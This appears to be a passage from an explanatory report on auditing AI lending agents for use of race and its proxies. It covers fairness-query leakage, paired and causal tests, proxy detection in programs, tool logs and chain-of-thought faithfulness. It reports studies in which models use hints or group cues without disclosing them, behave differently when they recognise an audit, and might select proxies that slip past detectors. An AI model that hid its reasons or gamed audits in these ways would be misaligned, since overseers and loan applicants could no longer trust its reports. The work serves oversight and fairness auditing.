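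### Fairness scores that reveal group membership

Fairness checks usually require data on the protected attribute, so some lenders separate model building from checking. Developers build models without seeing applicants' race, while a compliance team that has this data tells them how large each model's racial gap is. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) showed that these reported gaps can reveal the race of every person in the test data.

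Suppose the test data cover ten applicants, six white and four Black. The developers' first model approves three of the white applicants and one of the Black applicants. The compliance team reports a gap of 25 percentage points (50% minus 25%). The developers then submit a second model that makes the same decisions but also approves one more applicant, Dana. If Dana is white, the white approval rate rises to 67% and the gap to 42 points. If Dana is Black, the Black approval rate rises to 50% and the gap disappears. The developers can therefore infer Dana's race from the second reported gap, although the compliance team has reported only group statistics.

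Approving one more person raises the gap by 1/N₁ if that person is in the first group and lowers it by 1/N₀ if they are in the second, where N₁ and N₀ are the group sizes. Developers could work out each person's group by changing one prediction at a time, but they can also change many at once. Each reported gap then gives an equation in which everyone's group is unknown, and enough equations determine every person's group. If one group is much smaller than the other, developers can sometimes do this with far fewer queries than there are people.

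Hamman and colleagues tested this on census data in which about 10% of people were Black and the rest white. They slightly varied the predictions of a reasonably accurate model and asked for the gap each time. They recovered everyone's race with 40 queries for 100 people and with 400 queries for 1,000 people. With 25 queries for 100 people, accuracy averaged over the two groups was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

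An agent that receives a fairness score after each attempt makes the same kind of query. It also has the predictions of every model it has tried, so after enough attempts it could solve for race and use the answers to train a model that predicts the race of new applicants. Hamman and colleagues used a purpose-built algorithm and did not test whether an agent would do this. But an agent that keeps changes that improve its fairness score uses some information about who belongs to which group, even if it never works out anyone's race.

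The compliance team can limit the leak by adding random noise to its answers. In the test with 100 people and 40 queries, noise that changed each answer by about 1.2 percentage points on average reduced recovery to 49%, no better than guessing. With an average change of 0.07 points, recovery was 67%. More queries require more noise, so if an agent tests hundreds of models, the team would have to either make its answers much less precise or limit how often the agent can ask.

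## Can tests of behaviour show that an agent ignores a variable?

A bank that has told its lending agent not to use race will want evidence that the agent complies. The bank can give the agent some cases and study its decisions, without examining the model or its notes. Tests of this kind differ in what they hold fixed, and each can detect only the influence of whatever it allows to vary.

### Changing one signal at a time

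A paired test compares a system's decisions on two cases that differ only in a signal of the forbidden variable. The method comes from field studies of hiring, in which researchers send employers the same résumé under different names. If decisions consistently change with the name, the name is the only part of the file that can explain the change.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to decisions that companies are starting to give to agents. The researchers invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, and gave each profile six names that signalled a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions, each in a separate call so that a model never saw the other versions of a profile.

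An earlier draft of the study seemed to show substantial bias. It compared two gaps: the one between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores, and the one between two runs on an identical input. The first was about 2.4 times the second. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers are. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 2.534σ for six draws and 1.128σ for two, so a model that ignored names completely would still produce a ratio of

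2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

Nearly all of the apparent bias came from this mismatch. The spread of scores across names should be compared with the spread across six repeated runs. The median ratio of the two was 0.88 among the results with a stable noise estimate, so changing the name typically spread the scores no more than chance would.

A bias smaller than the noise can still show up if it recurs across profiles. To look for one, Morla and colleagues shuffled each profile's six scores among its six names 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups' averages were as far apart as the real ones. Of the 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt they tested, four had differences between groups that chance was unlikely to produce, all in hiring. In all four, white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. In one, the model advanced 50% of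 profiles with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a ratio that would fail the four-fifths rule.

The direction matches what Karvonen and Marks found with realistic résumés. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also reports that models chose women more often than men and Black candidates more often than white ones. But names also signal social class, and the raters in a separate check often thought that people with the Hispanic names were born abroad. A difference between names is therefore not purely a response to race.

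A result of "no difference" is weaker evidence than it looks. With 24 profiles and two runs of each, the shuffling test would detect a shift of 0.8 times the standard deviation of the noise 98% of the time, but a shift of 0.5 times only 66% of the time. A model can also hide a bias by giving almost every applicant the same decision. One of the Claude models approved 94% of the loan applications that were meant to be borderline, and a model that approved everyone would pass every paired test. An examiner should therefore check that the model's decisions respond to real differences between applicants.

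The larger gap here is that AgentFairBench never executed a tool. In its most agent-like condition, the model could ask for one more piece of information before deciding, but it received nothing back. The results concern a name already in the file, so they don't show what an agent would do with a profile page it found itself.

### Signals the tester did not vary

An agent can use proxies and still pass a paired test, because the test checks only the signal that the tester changed. Suppose the lending agent ignores names and guesses each applicant's group from the neighbourhood and school flags. Swapping the names on a file would never change its decision, so the agent would pass.

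Varying a real proxy may not expose the agent either. With the 11.1% cutoff from the earlier example, the agent approves only applicants with both flags off. If the tester changes the school in a file where the neighbourhood flag is on, the agent declines both versions. To see the decision change, the tester would have to change the school in a file where the neighbourhood flag is off, or change both flags together. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so trying them all is impractical.

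Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, describe a test that does not require choosing the signal in advance. A program searches for small changes to a rejected applicant's file that would get the loan approved. A second model, trained to predict gender from the same features, then classifies the altered file. In their example, Anna's loan is approved once the program changes the length of her employment contract, her income and her regular transactions, and the second model classifies her altered file as a man's. If the predicted gender changes much more often for women than for men, the lender may be favouring files that resemble men's.

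This method can reveal a combination of features that no one suspected. But it would also flag a lender that relied on income for good reasons in a population where men earn more. A high rate of such changes therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove proxy use.

A model may also recognise that somebody is testing it. Four profiles that are identical except for names associated with different racial groups look like an audit. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compares such sets with disguised ones, in which the candidates' qualifications also vary, in a balanced way that still allows the effect of race to be calculated across many sets. It also shows the model the earlier request in a separate session and asks what the request was for. According to the paper's subtitle, the effects of the test's design "rival demographic bias". Passing an obvious test is therefore poor evidence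 of how a model behaves in ordinary work.

### Comparing applicants who are alike

Instead of altering files, an examiner can use records of real decisions and compare applicants who are alike in the ways that ought to matter. The formal version is a test of conditional independence, which requires that learning X reveals nothing more about Y once Z is known:

p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z)

Here X is race, Y is the agent's decision, and Z is whatever the bank accepts as a reason for treating applicants differently. The test's result depends heavily on the choice of Z. Suppose that 80% of the first group and 40% of the second have stable incomes, as in the earlier example, and that the flags depend only on group. One agent approves applicants who have both flags off, and another approves applicants with stable incomes.

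| Whom the examiner compares | Agent that uses the flags: approvals in first and second group | Agent that uses income stability: approvals in first and second group |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 64% and 4% | 80% and 40% |
| Applicants who would repay | 64% and 4% | 84% and 48% |
| Applicants with the same income stability | 64% and 4% | No difference |
| Applicants with identical files | No difference | No difference |

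Only the comparison by income stability distinguishes the two agents. Both agents pass the comparison of identical files, because a system that decides from the file alone treats identical files the same way, however much it relies on proxies. An examiner who conditions on every input also conditions on the proxies, and so cannot detect their use. Both agents fail the comparison among people who would repay, which is a standard fairness criterion.

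An agent could also use race to pass the comparison by income stability. It could look up applicants' race and even out approval rates between races at each level of stability.

There is also a mathematical obstacle. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if the conditioning variable Z is continuous, a test that wrongly reports dependence at most, say, 5% of the time whenever conditional independence holds will also detect real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever form the dependence takes and however large the sample. Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

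Suppose that Z is income, measured exactly. No two applicants have the same income, so the examiner has to compare people with similar incomes. If the agent's decisions about them differ by race, it may be using race. But it may instead be using only income, with a rule whose decisions change sharply between similar incomes in a way that happens to match small racial differences in income. Such a rule exists for any finite set of data. A test that never mistakes these rules for the use of race therefore cannot detect the use of race either.

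Testing is still useful despite the theorem, because the theorem covers every conceivable rule, including absurd ones. But an examiner must add an assumption, and the result is only as good as that assumption. Shah and Peters offer a test with a fairly mild one, that race and the decision can each be predicted accurately enough from Z. The examiner makes both predictions and checks whether their errors are correlated. The test would still miss an agent that penalised Black applicants with high incomes and favoured those with low incomes to the same degree, since the two effects would cancel out.

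The obstacle disappears in two situations. If Z takes only a few values, such as stable and unstable income, the examiner can test separately for each value. A valid test also exists if the examiner knows the probability of each race given Z. Examiners rarely know this probability for real applicants, but an experimenter can set it by assigning race at random.

### Screening the features

A bank may prefer to look for proxies before the agent makes any decisions. The AUC test that Ceccon and colleagues use gives a single score for how well the features reveal group membership across everyone, so it can miss a feature that reveals a lot about only a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives the example of a yes-or-no feature that is on for only 1% of people. In one simulation, about 92% of those people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population, yet the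 feature's AUC was 0.51.

Sharma's test therefore examines each feature's most revealing region, meaning the value or range of values with the highest share of group members. It flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold T. A fixed threshold such as 95% would treat groups unequally, because a small group starts from a much lower share. Sharma instead fixes the strength of the evidence, measured by the Bayes factor B. This is the likelihood ratio used earlier: how common the region is inside the group, divided by how common it is outside. For a group that makes up a share π of the population,

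T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

| Group's share of the population | Bayes factor needed to reach a 95% share | Threshold when B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

Under a fixed 95% threshold, a feature value could be 291 times as common inside the 3% group as outside it and still pass, because only 90% of the people with that value would belong to the group. With B set at 19, the test would flag any value for which at least 37% of the people who have it belong to the group.

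The choice of B is a matter of judgement. Sharma suggests calibrating it against features that lenders already regard as acceptable, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which has patents pending on some of these methods and so has an interest in a test that lenders can apply at scale. (The paper also describes a way to adjust flagged features instead of deleting them.)

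The test checks features one at a time, as Sharma acknowledges. The neighbourhood flag has a Bayes factor of 4, so it passes easily when B is 19. Three such flags that are independent within each group would all pass, but an applicant with all three on is 64 times as likely to come from the second group as from the first. Warehouse and shift, in the earlier example, would also each pass, although together they determine a worker's sex exactly.

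The test can also flag a feature that the system doesn't use, because it measures what a feature could reveal. In the example by Lindholm and colleagues, the price did not depend on a feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with the protected characteristic. If the bank uses an agent, it has no list of features to screen in advance. Sharma suggests running a classifier on the text that a language model receives, and a bank could do this with every search result. But the classifier would have to read everything the agent had gathered so far, since an agent can combine a surname from one page with an address from another.

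### How much reliance the evidence supports

A test can show that an agent responds to a proxy such as postcode or occupation, but the size of the response is hard to interpret because the proxy may carry real information about the outcome. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) compares a model's response with the response the evidence would justify.

The researchers showed four models pairs of simulated patients and asked which patient should have priority. Each patient had several numeric fields with clinical names. Some fields always helped to predict risk. Others were proxies, whose values shifted with a group label hidden from the models. The researchers set how much the proxies added to risk, sometimes to zero. To measure how much a model relied on the proxies, they replaced one patient's proxy values with those the patient would have had in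 the other group, and recorded how much the probability of choosing that patient changed. They also fitted a standard statistical method, Bayesian linear regression, to the 80 labelled examples in the models' prompts and calculated the same quantity for it.

When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, but the models' choices still shifted by 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. As Wu and Xiao made the proxies more informative, the regression's reliance rose to 23 points, while the models' reliance barely changed. For each extra point of reliance in the regression, reliance rose by an average of 0.05 points in three of the models. In repeated measurements, it rose by 0.28 points for GPT-5.6 Terra, still far below 1.

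DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the evidence justified none, and 21 points when the evidence justified 23. A test that reported only the change in decisions could not distinguish these results, although the first is almost entirely unwarranted and the second is about right.

The models seem to have treated larger numbers as signs of greater need. When Wu and Xiao replaced "level 1" to "level 4" with arbitrary two-letter codes, Qwen's reliance fell from 27 points to 10 and Sonnet's from 9 to about zero. Credit tiers and income bands are ordered in the same way. But order doesn't explain everything. In a test with real hospital records, changing a patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid shifted Sonnet's choices by 40 points, when the rule Wu and Xiao had set for that test justified a shift of 10.

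The models used proxies that gave them no advantage, which complicates the argument from incentives. The problem did not show in their accuracy either. Sonnet misranked similar shares of pairs in two conditions (27.3% and 25.8%), but its reliance was +10 points in one and −8 in the other. An examiner therefore cannot assume that a model ignores a proxy just because the proxy is useless or the model performs well. The study does not show whether an agent would look for such fields, because the models received all their information in the prompt.

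A model could also pass this test while breaking an exclusion rule. In the lending example, an agent that predicts 18% with the neighbourhood flag on and 12% with it off relies on the flag exactly as much as the evidence supports, yet the flag's whole effect comes from what it reveals about group. Wu and Xiao leave open whether a given use is lawful or fair. Their test can identify reliance that predictive value can't justify, but not reliance that is accurate and forbidden.

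### Which causal paths the rule allows

To separate those cases, an examiner needs to know why a feature predicts the outcome. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) gives two definitions of discrimination. Both are based on the paths along which a protected attribute influences a decision, but they differ in what they treat as suspect.

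The stricter definition treats every path from the attribute to the decision as discriminatory unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, a variable whose influence people accept as legitimate. The paper's example is a well-known dispute about admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than men overall, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments their chances were slightly better than men's. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap is not discriminatory. People have to judge whether it is one, because admissions data can't show whether its influence is legitimate.

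The more permissive definition allows every path except those that run through a designated proxy P, such as a name or a neighbourhood. A decision R is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to any value p or p′ would leave the distribution of decisions the same:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The "do" means that somebody intervenes to set the proxy, as opposed to selecting people who already have that value. This differs from editing one line of a file, because the proxy may have consequences of its own. Suppose living in a certain neighbourhood raises people's bills and so reduces their savings by £2,000, and a bank's score adds 3 points for every £1,000 saved. Two versions of the score then behave as follows:

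| Score | Edit the neighbourhood in the file only | Move the person to the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Uses savings, ignores neighbourhood | No change | Falls by 6 points |
| Uses savings, adds 6 points for the neighbourhood | Rises by 6 points | No change |

A simple paired test would pass the first score and fail the second, whereas the causal definition fails the first and passes the second. The second score is free of proxy discrimination only because it takes the neighbourhood as an input and corrects for it. Deleting the proxy is enough to prevent proxy discrimination only when the proxy does not affect any of the other features.

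Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no test based only on recorded data can decide in general whether a predictor meets the stricter definition. Different causal structures can produce identical records of attributes, features, outcomes and predictions, and the predictor may be discriminatory under one but not another. The examiner therefore needs assumptions about the causes or an experiment that intervenes on them, because more loan records would not help.

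### When nobody recorded the attribute

Most of these tests require the examiner to know each person's group. If nobody recorded it, an examiner can estimate it with BISG, as the CFPB did in a car-loan case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million. But *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that such estimates generally cannot determine the gap in approval rates between groups, even with unlimited data.

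Suppose a district has 50 Black and 50 white applicants and the bank approves 50 of the 100. If the bank knows only these totals, the approved applicants could all be white or all be Black. If 98 of the 100 applicants were Black, the approval rate for Black applicants would be between 49% and 51%. Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate the full range of gaps in approval rates that the data allow, which is narrow only when the proxies are highly informative.

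Many audits assign each person to the most likely group and report a single figure for the gap between groups, which can be too high or too low. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that the result depends on how errors in assigning people to groups are related to the decisions. For example, if Black applicants in mostly white areas get loans more often than other Black applicants, and the audit counts them as white, it overstates the gap between Black and white applicants.

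Errors unrelated to the decisions shrink the gap instead. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) prove that with two groups and errors of this kind, the measured gap is off by at most the true gap multiplied by the sum of the two error rates. If the true gap is 20 points and 15% of the people assigned to each group belong to the other, the audit could understate it by 6 points. In one test, they guessed race from surnames in data on criminal defendants and measured a disparity of 0.02 when the true figure was above 0.10. The guesses also made the less fair of two types of model look fairer.

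An auditor can measure the gap in approval rates between groups without labelling individuals. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021) estimate each group's share of approved and rejected applicants, and calculate the gap from those shares. Two of their methods measured gaps accurately but were poor at identifying any one person's group. A bank could use such a method to check approval rates without building a program that guesses each applicant's race, but it would still learn only about outcomes.

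### Testing a whole run

None of these tests covers the information that an agent gathers for itself. In PrivacyPeek, Zhang and colleagues recorded what agents acquired but not whether it changed a decision. A test of both would have to run the agent from start to finish in a simulated web whose contents the experimenter controls. For the lending agent, it could work as follows:

1. Invent a set of applicants and fix the facts that the agent may use, such as income, debts and repayment history.
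2. Assign each applicant to a group by tossing a coin. Then generate everything that group membership would affect, including surnames, addresses, club memberships and photographs, and put it on the pages that the agent can search.
3. Supply records of past loans in which group helps to predict default, so that the agent would gain by recovering it.
4. Tell the agent not to use group membership, and run it many times on each applicant under both assignments. Record every tool result and every decision.
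5. Repeat the runs with the revealing pages removed, so that the agent has no route to the variable.

The coin toss deals with the problem that Shah and Peters identified. The experimenter knows that each applicant, whatever their income, had an even chance of being in either group, so a consistent difference in decisions between the groups must come from the assignment. The experimenter also knows everyone's group and has intervened on it and its consequences, as the causal definitions require.

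The fifth step measures noise. Without the revealing pages, an applicant looks the same to the agent under both assignments, so any difference between the agent's decisions is random. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) defines a similar standard, called decision noninterference, for whether irrelevant details of a run's state affect a security verdict. The verdict must have the same distribution whatever those details are. One run can never reveal a violation, and if the system varies from run to run, an influence is detectable only where it exceeds that variation.

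The experimenter can also plant substitutes that are progressively harder to find, and run the agent separately with each:

| What the simulated web contains | What a difference in decisions would show |
|---|---|
| A page that states the applicant's group | The agent used something it had read |
| A surname, an address and a census table | The agent, or code it wrote, combined ordinary facts |
| Two entries that reveal group only together | The agent found a proxy that screening single features would miss |
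| Any of these, with group no longer predicting default | The agent used group even though it gained nothing |

Comparing the paired runs step by step is difficult because an agent that reads a different page may make entirely different searches afterwards. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares runs of an agent with and without an added skill by dividing each run into phases, such as reading and writing, and aligning the phases instead of the individual steps. The same approach could show where two lending runs diverged.

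Replaying part of a run would show whether an agent used a variable or only recovered it. The experimenter would stop the agent just after it retrieved a revealing page, replace the page with one that indicates the other group, and let the agent continue. If the decision changed consistently over many replays, the agent used the variable. If it never changed, the agent recovered the variable but ignored it, which would satisfy a ban on use but not a ban on recovery. Morla and colleagues define bias at a single component of an agent in this way, but their benchmark measured only final decisions.

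An agent would need many runs to pass such a test convincingly. The experimenter needs about 1,600 runs under each assignment, or fewer if pairing removes much of the noise, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in an approval rate near 50%. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per attempt for their searching agents, and at that price 3,200 runs would cost $3,200 to $12,800. Rare violations are harder to exclude. If the agent never looks up an applicant's group in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300 lookups among 100,000 applicants.

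The simulated web also has to resemble the real one, because an agent that notices that every page is invented may behave differently, just as a model may when it recognises an audit. The test covers any combination of simulated traces that the agent finds, including ones the experimenter never thought of as a proxy. But the experimenter can generate only traces that somebody already knows about, such as a published link between surnames and race. An agent that tries hundreds of features against real loan records may well find a correlation that nobody had noticed and that the simulation therefore lacked.

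## Can inspecting an agent's data, reasoning and internals show it?

As well as the decisions of its own lending agent, a bank can read the log of tool calls, the code the agent wrote and the reasoning it produced before deciding. If the bank has the model's weights, it can also examine the internal activations.

### What a tool log can establish

A complete tool log lists every call an agent made and everything that came back, so an auditor can check whether a page stating an applicant's race reached the agent. Zhang and colleagues audited agents this way, but they had invented the records and knew which items to look for. A bank checking real web pages has to recognise indications of race in any form, such as membership of an association of Black accountants.

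The log also doesn't record inferences the agent makes without a tool. Dasanaike found that language models can often infer race from little more than a name. A lending agent could infer race this way while reading an applicant's file, and the log would contain nothing unusual.

Computer security has a stricter standard called non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. They had in mind systems whose users have different levels of clearance. Such a system satisfies non-interference if nothing the cleared users do affects what the other users see. For a program f that receives a secret s and other inputs x, the condition is

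f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every x, s and s′

Programmers can use information-flow tracking to keep a secret, and anything computed from it, out of a program's output. They label the secret, and every value the program computes from a labelled value inherits the label. The system then stops labelled values from reaching the output.

With a language model, this tracking is very coarse, because any word in the context can affect every word the model writes afterwards. Once a labelled page enters the context, all later searches, notes and decisions get its label. The tracker can then show only that the decision may have depended on the page. If no labelled page enters the context, the bank has a guarantee that the labelled material did not influence the decision.

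But the guarantee covers only what somebody has labelled. Suppose the bank labels the race column, and the agent approves the applicants whose neighbourhood and school flags are both off. Changing only the race entry never changes a decision, so the agent satisfies non-interference with respect to race, even though it approves 64% of the first group and 4% of the second.

This happens because the definition lets s and x vary separately, and so ignores how they are related in the population. A proxy works only because of that relationship. The bank could label the two flags too, but labelling every feature that correlates with race would mean labelling most of the file.

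### Finding a proxy inside a program

In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) accept that a system with enough background knowledge will always be able to infer a sensitive fact. They ask instead that the system "simulate ignorance" by not letting any such inference affect its decisions.

To check this, they split a program into an intermediate computation and the rest of the program, which receives the result. The program has proxy use of a forbidden variable if there is any way to split it such that:

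- the intermediate result is strongly associated with the forbidden variable, and
- changing that result can change the program's output.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same researchers, illustrates the definition with a bank that offers loans in four postcodes. Everyone in w₁ and w₂ is white, and everyone in b₁ and b₂ is Black. The bank also knows whether each person has shown high or low interest in borrowing, which is unrelated to race. Suppose the four postcodes are the same size and half the people in each have shown high interest.

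| Rule for offering a loan | Offers to white people | Offers to Black people | Proxy use of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode is w₁ or w₂ | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Postcode is w₁ or b₁ (the suburbs) | 50% | 50% | No |
| Postcode is w₁ or w₂ and interest is high, or postcode is b₁ or b₂ and interest is low | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The rule in the last row conceals discrimination. Black people receive as many offers as white people, but the bank makes those offers to the people least likely to accept. A comparison of offer rates could not distinguish this rule from the harmless one about suburbs. An examiner who can read the program can distinguish them as follows:

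1. Write the rule as a decision tree that first asks whether the postcode is b₁ or b₂. Cut out that test and call its result U.
2. Measure the association between U and race. Each determines the other, so the association is 1, the maximum.
3. Measure the influence of U by giving each person the value of U that belongs to another person chosen at random. The new value differs half the time, and whenever it does, the decision changes. The influence is therefore 0.5.

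In the suburban rule, the test "postcode is w₁ or b₁" also has an influence of 0.5, but its association with race is zero.

Datta and colleagues measure the association between an intermediate result X and a forbidden variable Z as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known. The formula requires prediction in both directions. A person's exact postcode reveals their race in this example, but their race does not reveal their exact postcode, so having postcodes in the data does not count as a perfect proxy. The test for b₁ or b₂ does count.

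An examiner has to set thresholds for association and influence, and the association scale can be misleading. The neighbourhood flag identifies a person's group correctly 80% of the time, but its association is only 0.16. The combined test "both flags off" scores 0.21. Someone must also judge whether a proxy that exceeds the thresholds is acceptable. In one credit dataset, for example, unemployment was associated with gender, but Datta and colleagues suggest that a lender might justify using it.

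This method can find combinations of features that a screen of single features would miss. In the warehouse example, shift and warehouse each have an association of 0 with sex, but a line of code that used both to work out a worker's sex would have an association of 1. The method checks only combinations that the program computes, so it doesn't flag data merely because somebody could use them to infer sex.

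Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict high incomes without gender as an input, and its first split was on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Their software can repair such a tree by replacing parts of it with constants. Here it kept the relationship split and removed a later split on education, which was enough to bring the proxy's influence below the threshold.

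Rewriting a program can change the verdict without changing any of the program's decisions, because two programs can give the same output for everyone even though only one of them infers race as an intermediate step. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once. The method also assumes that whoever runs the system is not trying to evade detection, and it can miss a proxy spread over many expressions that each have little influence.

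These limits are less of a problem for the code an agent writes than for the agent itself. If the agent builds a scoring model, it is often a decision tree, a random forest or a logistic regression, all of which the researchers' software can analyse. The examiner needs a sample of people whose race is known, but can then check one program that applies to every applicant.

The agent's own language model is also a program, but its intermediate results are vast numbers of activations with no obvious meaning, and its inputs differ between applicants. If the scoring code uses a language model to rate each applicant, the examiner can test whether the rating is a proxy for race but can't determine how the model produced it.

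A bank should also keep the detector out of the agent's score. An agent that tries hundreds of programs and keeps the best one that passes would tend to select proxies that the detector misses.

### The reasons a model gives

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. If an agent writes "her surname suggests that she is Black", the bank has good evidence that the agent recovered race. A conclusion is much harder to draw when the reasoning does not mention race.

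*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which written reasoning would faithfully explain a decision. The most important condition for an exclusion rule is completeness, which means that the reasoning includes every important cause. The paper describes a 2023 experiment in which explanations failed this condition. Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the position.

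Later studies planted a hint in a question, kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and counted how often the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

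Training incentives can also affect whether a model reports what it used. According to Young's summary, when Chen and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting hints during training, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A lending agent trained only on profit might similarly learn to use a proxy without learning to report it.

How much the bank can detect also depends on which text it can see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model referred to the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither place. A bank that reads only the final explanation would miss about two-thirds of these cases. The study counted references by keyword, so some of them may not have acknowledged that the hint influenced the answer.

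### Undisclosed reasons in loan decisions

A loan application does not contain a planted answer, so we may learn little about lending from tests with hints. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for undisclosed influences on loan, hiring and university admission decisions. A language model read sample applications and suggested attributes that might matter. For each one, the software created two versions of each application, one promoting the attribute and one removing or reducing it, and checked whether decisions changed more often in one direction than the other. It reported an attribute only if the model making the decisions had cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

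Adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion to applications raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the version it rejected and said creditworthiness outweighed the ratio in the version it approved.

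The software also found undisclosed effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formality of writing, all of which may carry information about ethnicity. About a third of the effects it reported had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may be noise. But the loan result is based on 2,500 applications and would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Karvonen and Marks found the same gap between decisions and explanations when they changed the names on résumés.

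### Information that arrives through a tool

In those tests, the influential information was in the prompt. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether models are less likely to disclose their use of information when it comes from a tool. They asked questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and put the same text revealing the user's political views or other preferences either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that matched the user's preference, they counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt to it.

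All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the text came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when a summary stated it. A lending agent that finds a revealing web page is in much the same position, since it has to infer the applicant's group from raw text that a tool returned.

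Gema and colleagues asked a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to read the transcripts and judge whether each answer had been adapted to the user, but it reached an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.73. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer improved its judgments slightly when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool.

The researchers told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in disclosure between tool results and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information in the user's message.

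The experiment differs from a lending decision in two ways. The researchers scripted the tool call instead of letting the models choose it, and they did not tell the models to ignore the user's preferences. A model told to ignore race might disclose its use of race even less often, or it might refer to the instruction and so mention race more often.

### Errors without concealment

A model can misreport its reasons even when none of them are forbidden. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and the models were allowed to use all of them. After choosing, the model reported which attribute had mattered most.

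Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to each model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. The regression predicted 80.4% of the model's new choices. But the model named the regression's most important attribute only 61.0% of the time.

Some of these mismatches were close calls between two important attributes. To find out which account was better, the researchers took 314 disagreements and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the regression had identified changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The model's past choices were therefore a better guide to its reasons than its own report. The models were fairly small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 14B, so a leading model might report its reasons more accurately.

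*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that tests of this kind are too strict, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests may overstate the problem. Written reasoning always leaves something out, but it can still describe the main steps correctly. This defence is less useful to a bank with an exclusion rule, because reasoning that correctly describes an applicant's finances but omits a small effect of race would hide what the bank is looking for.

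Researchers have also tried to increase disclosure by steering, or adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that steered models still used some cues without acknowledging them, at rates from about 19% to 77% depending on the cue. The paper also warns that more frequent mentions may not mean more faithful reasoning, because steering may only draw the model's attention to the cue.

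### Attribution methods

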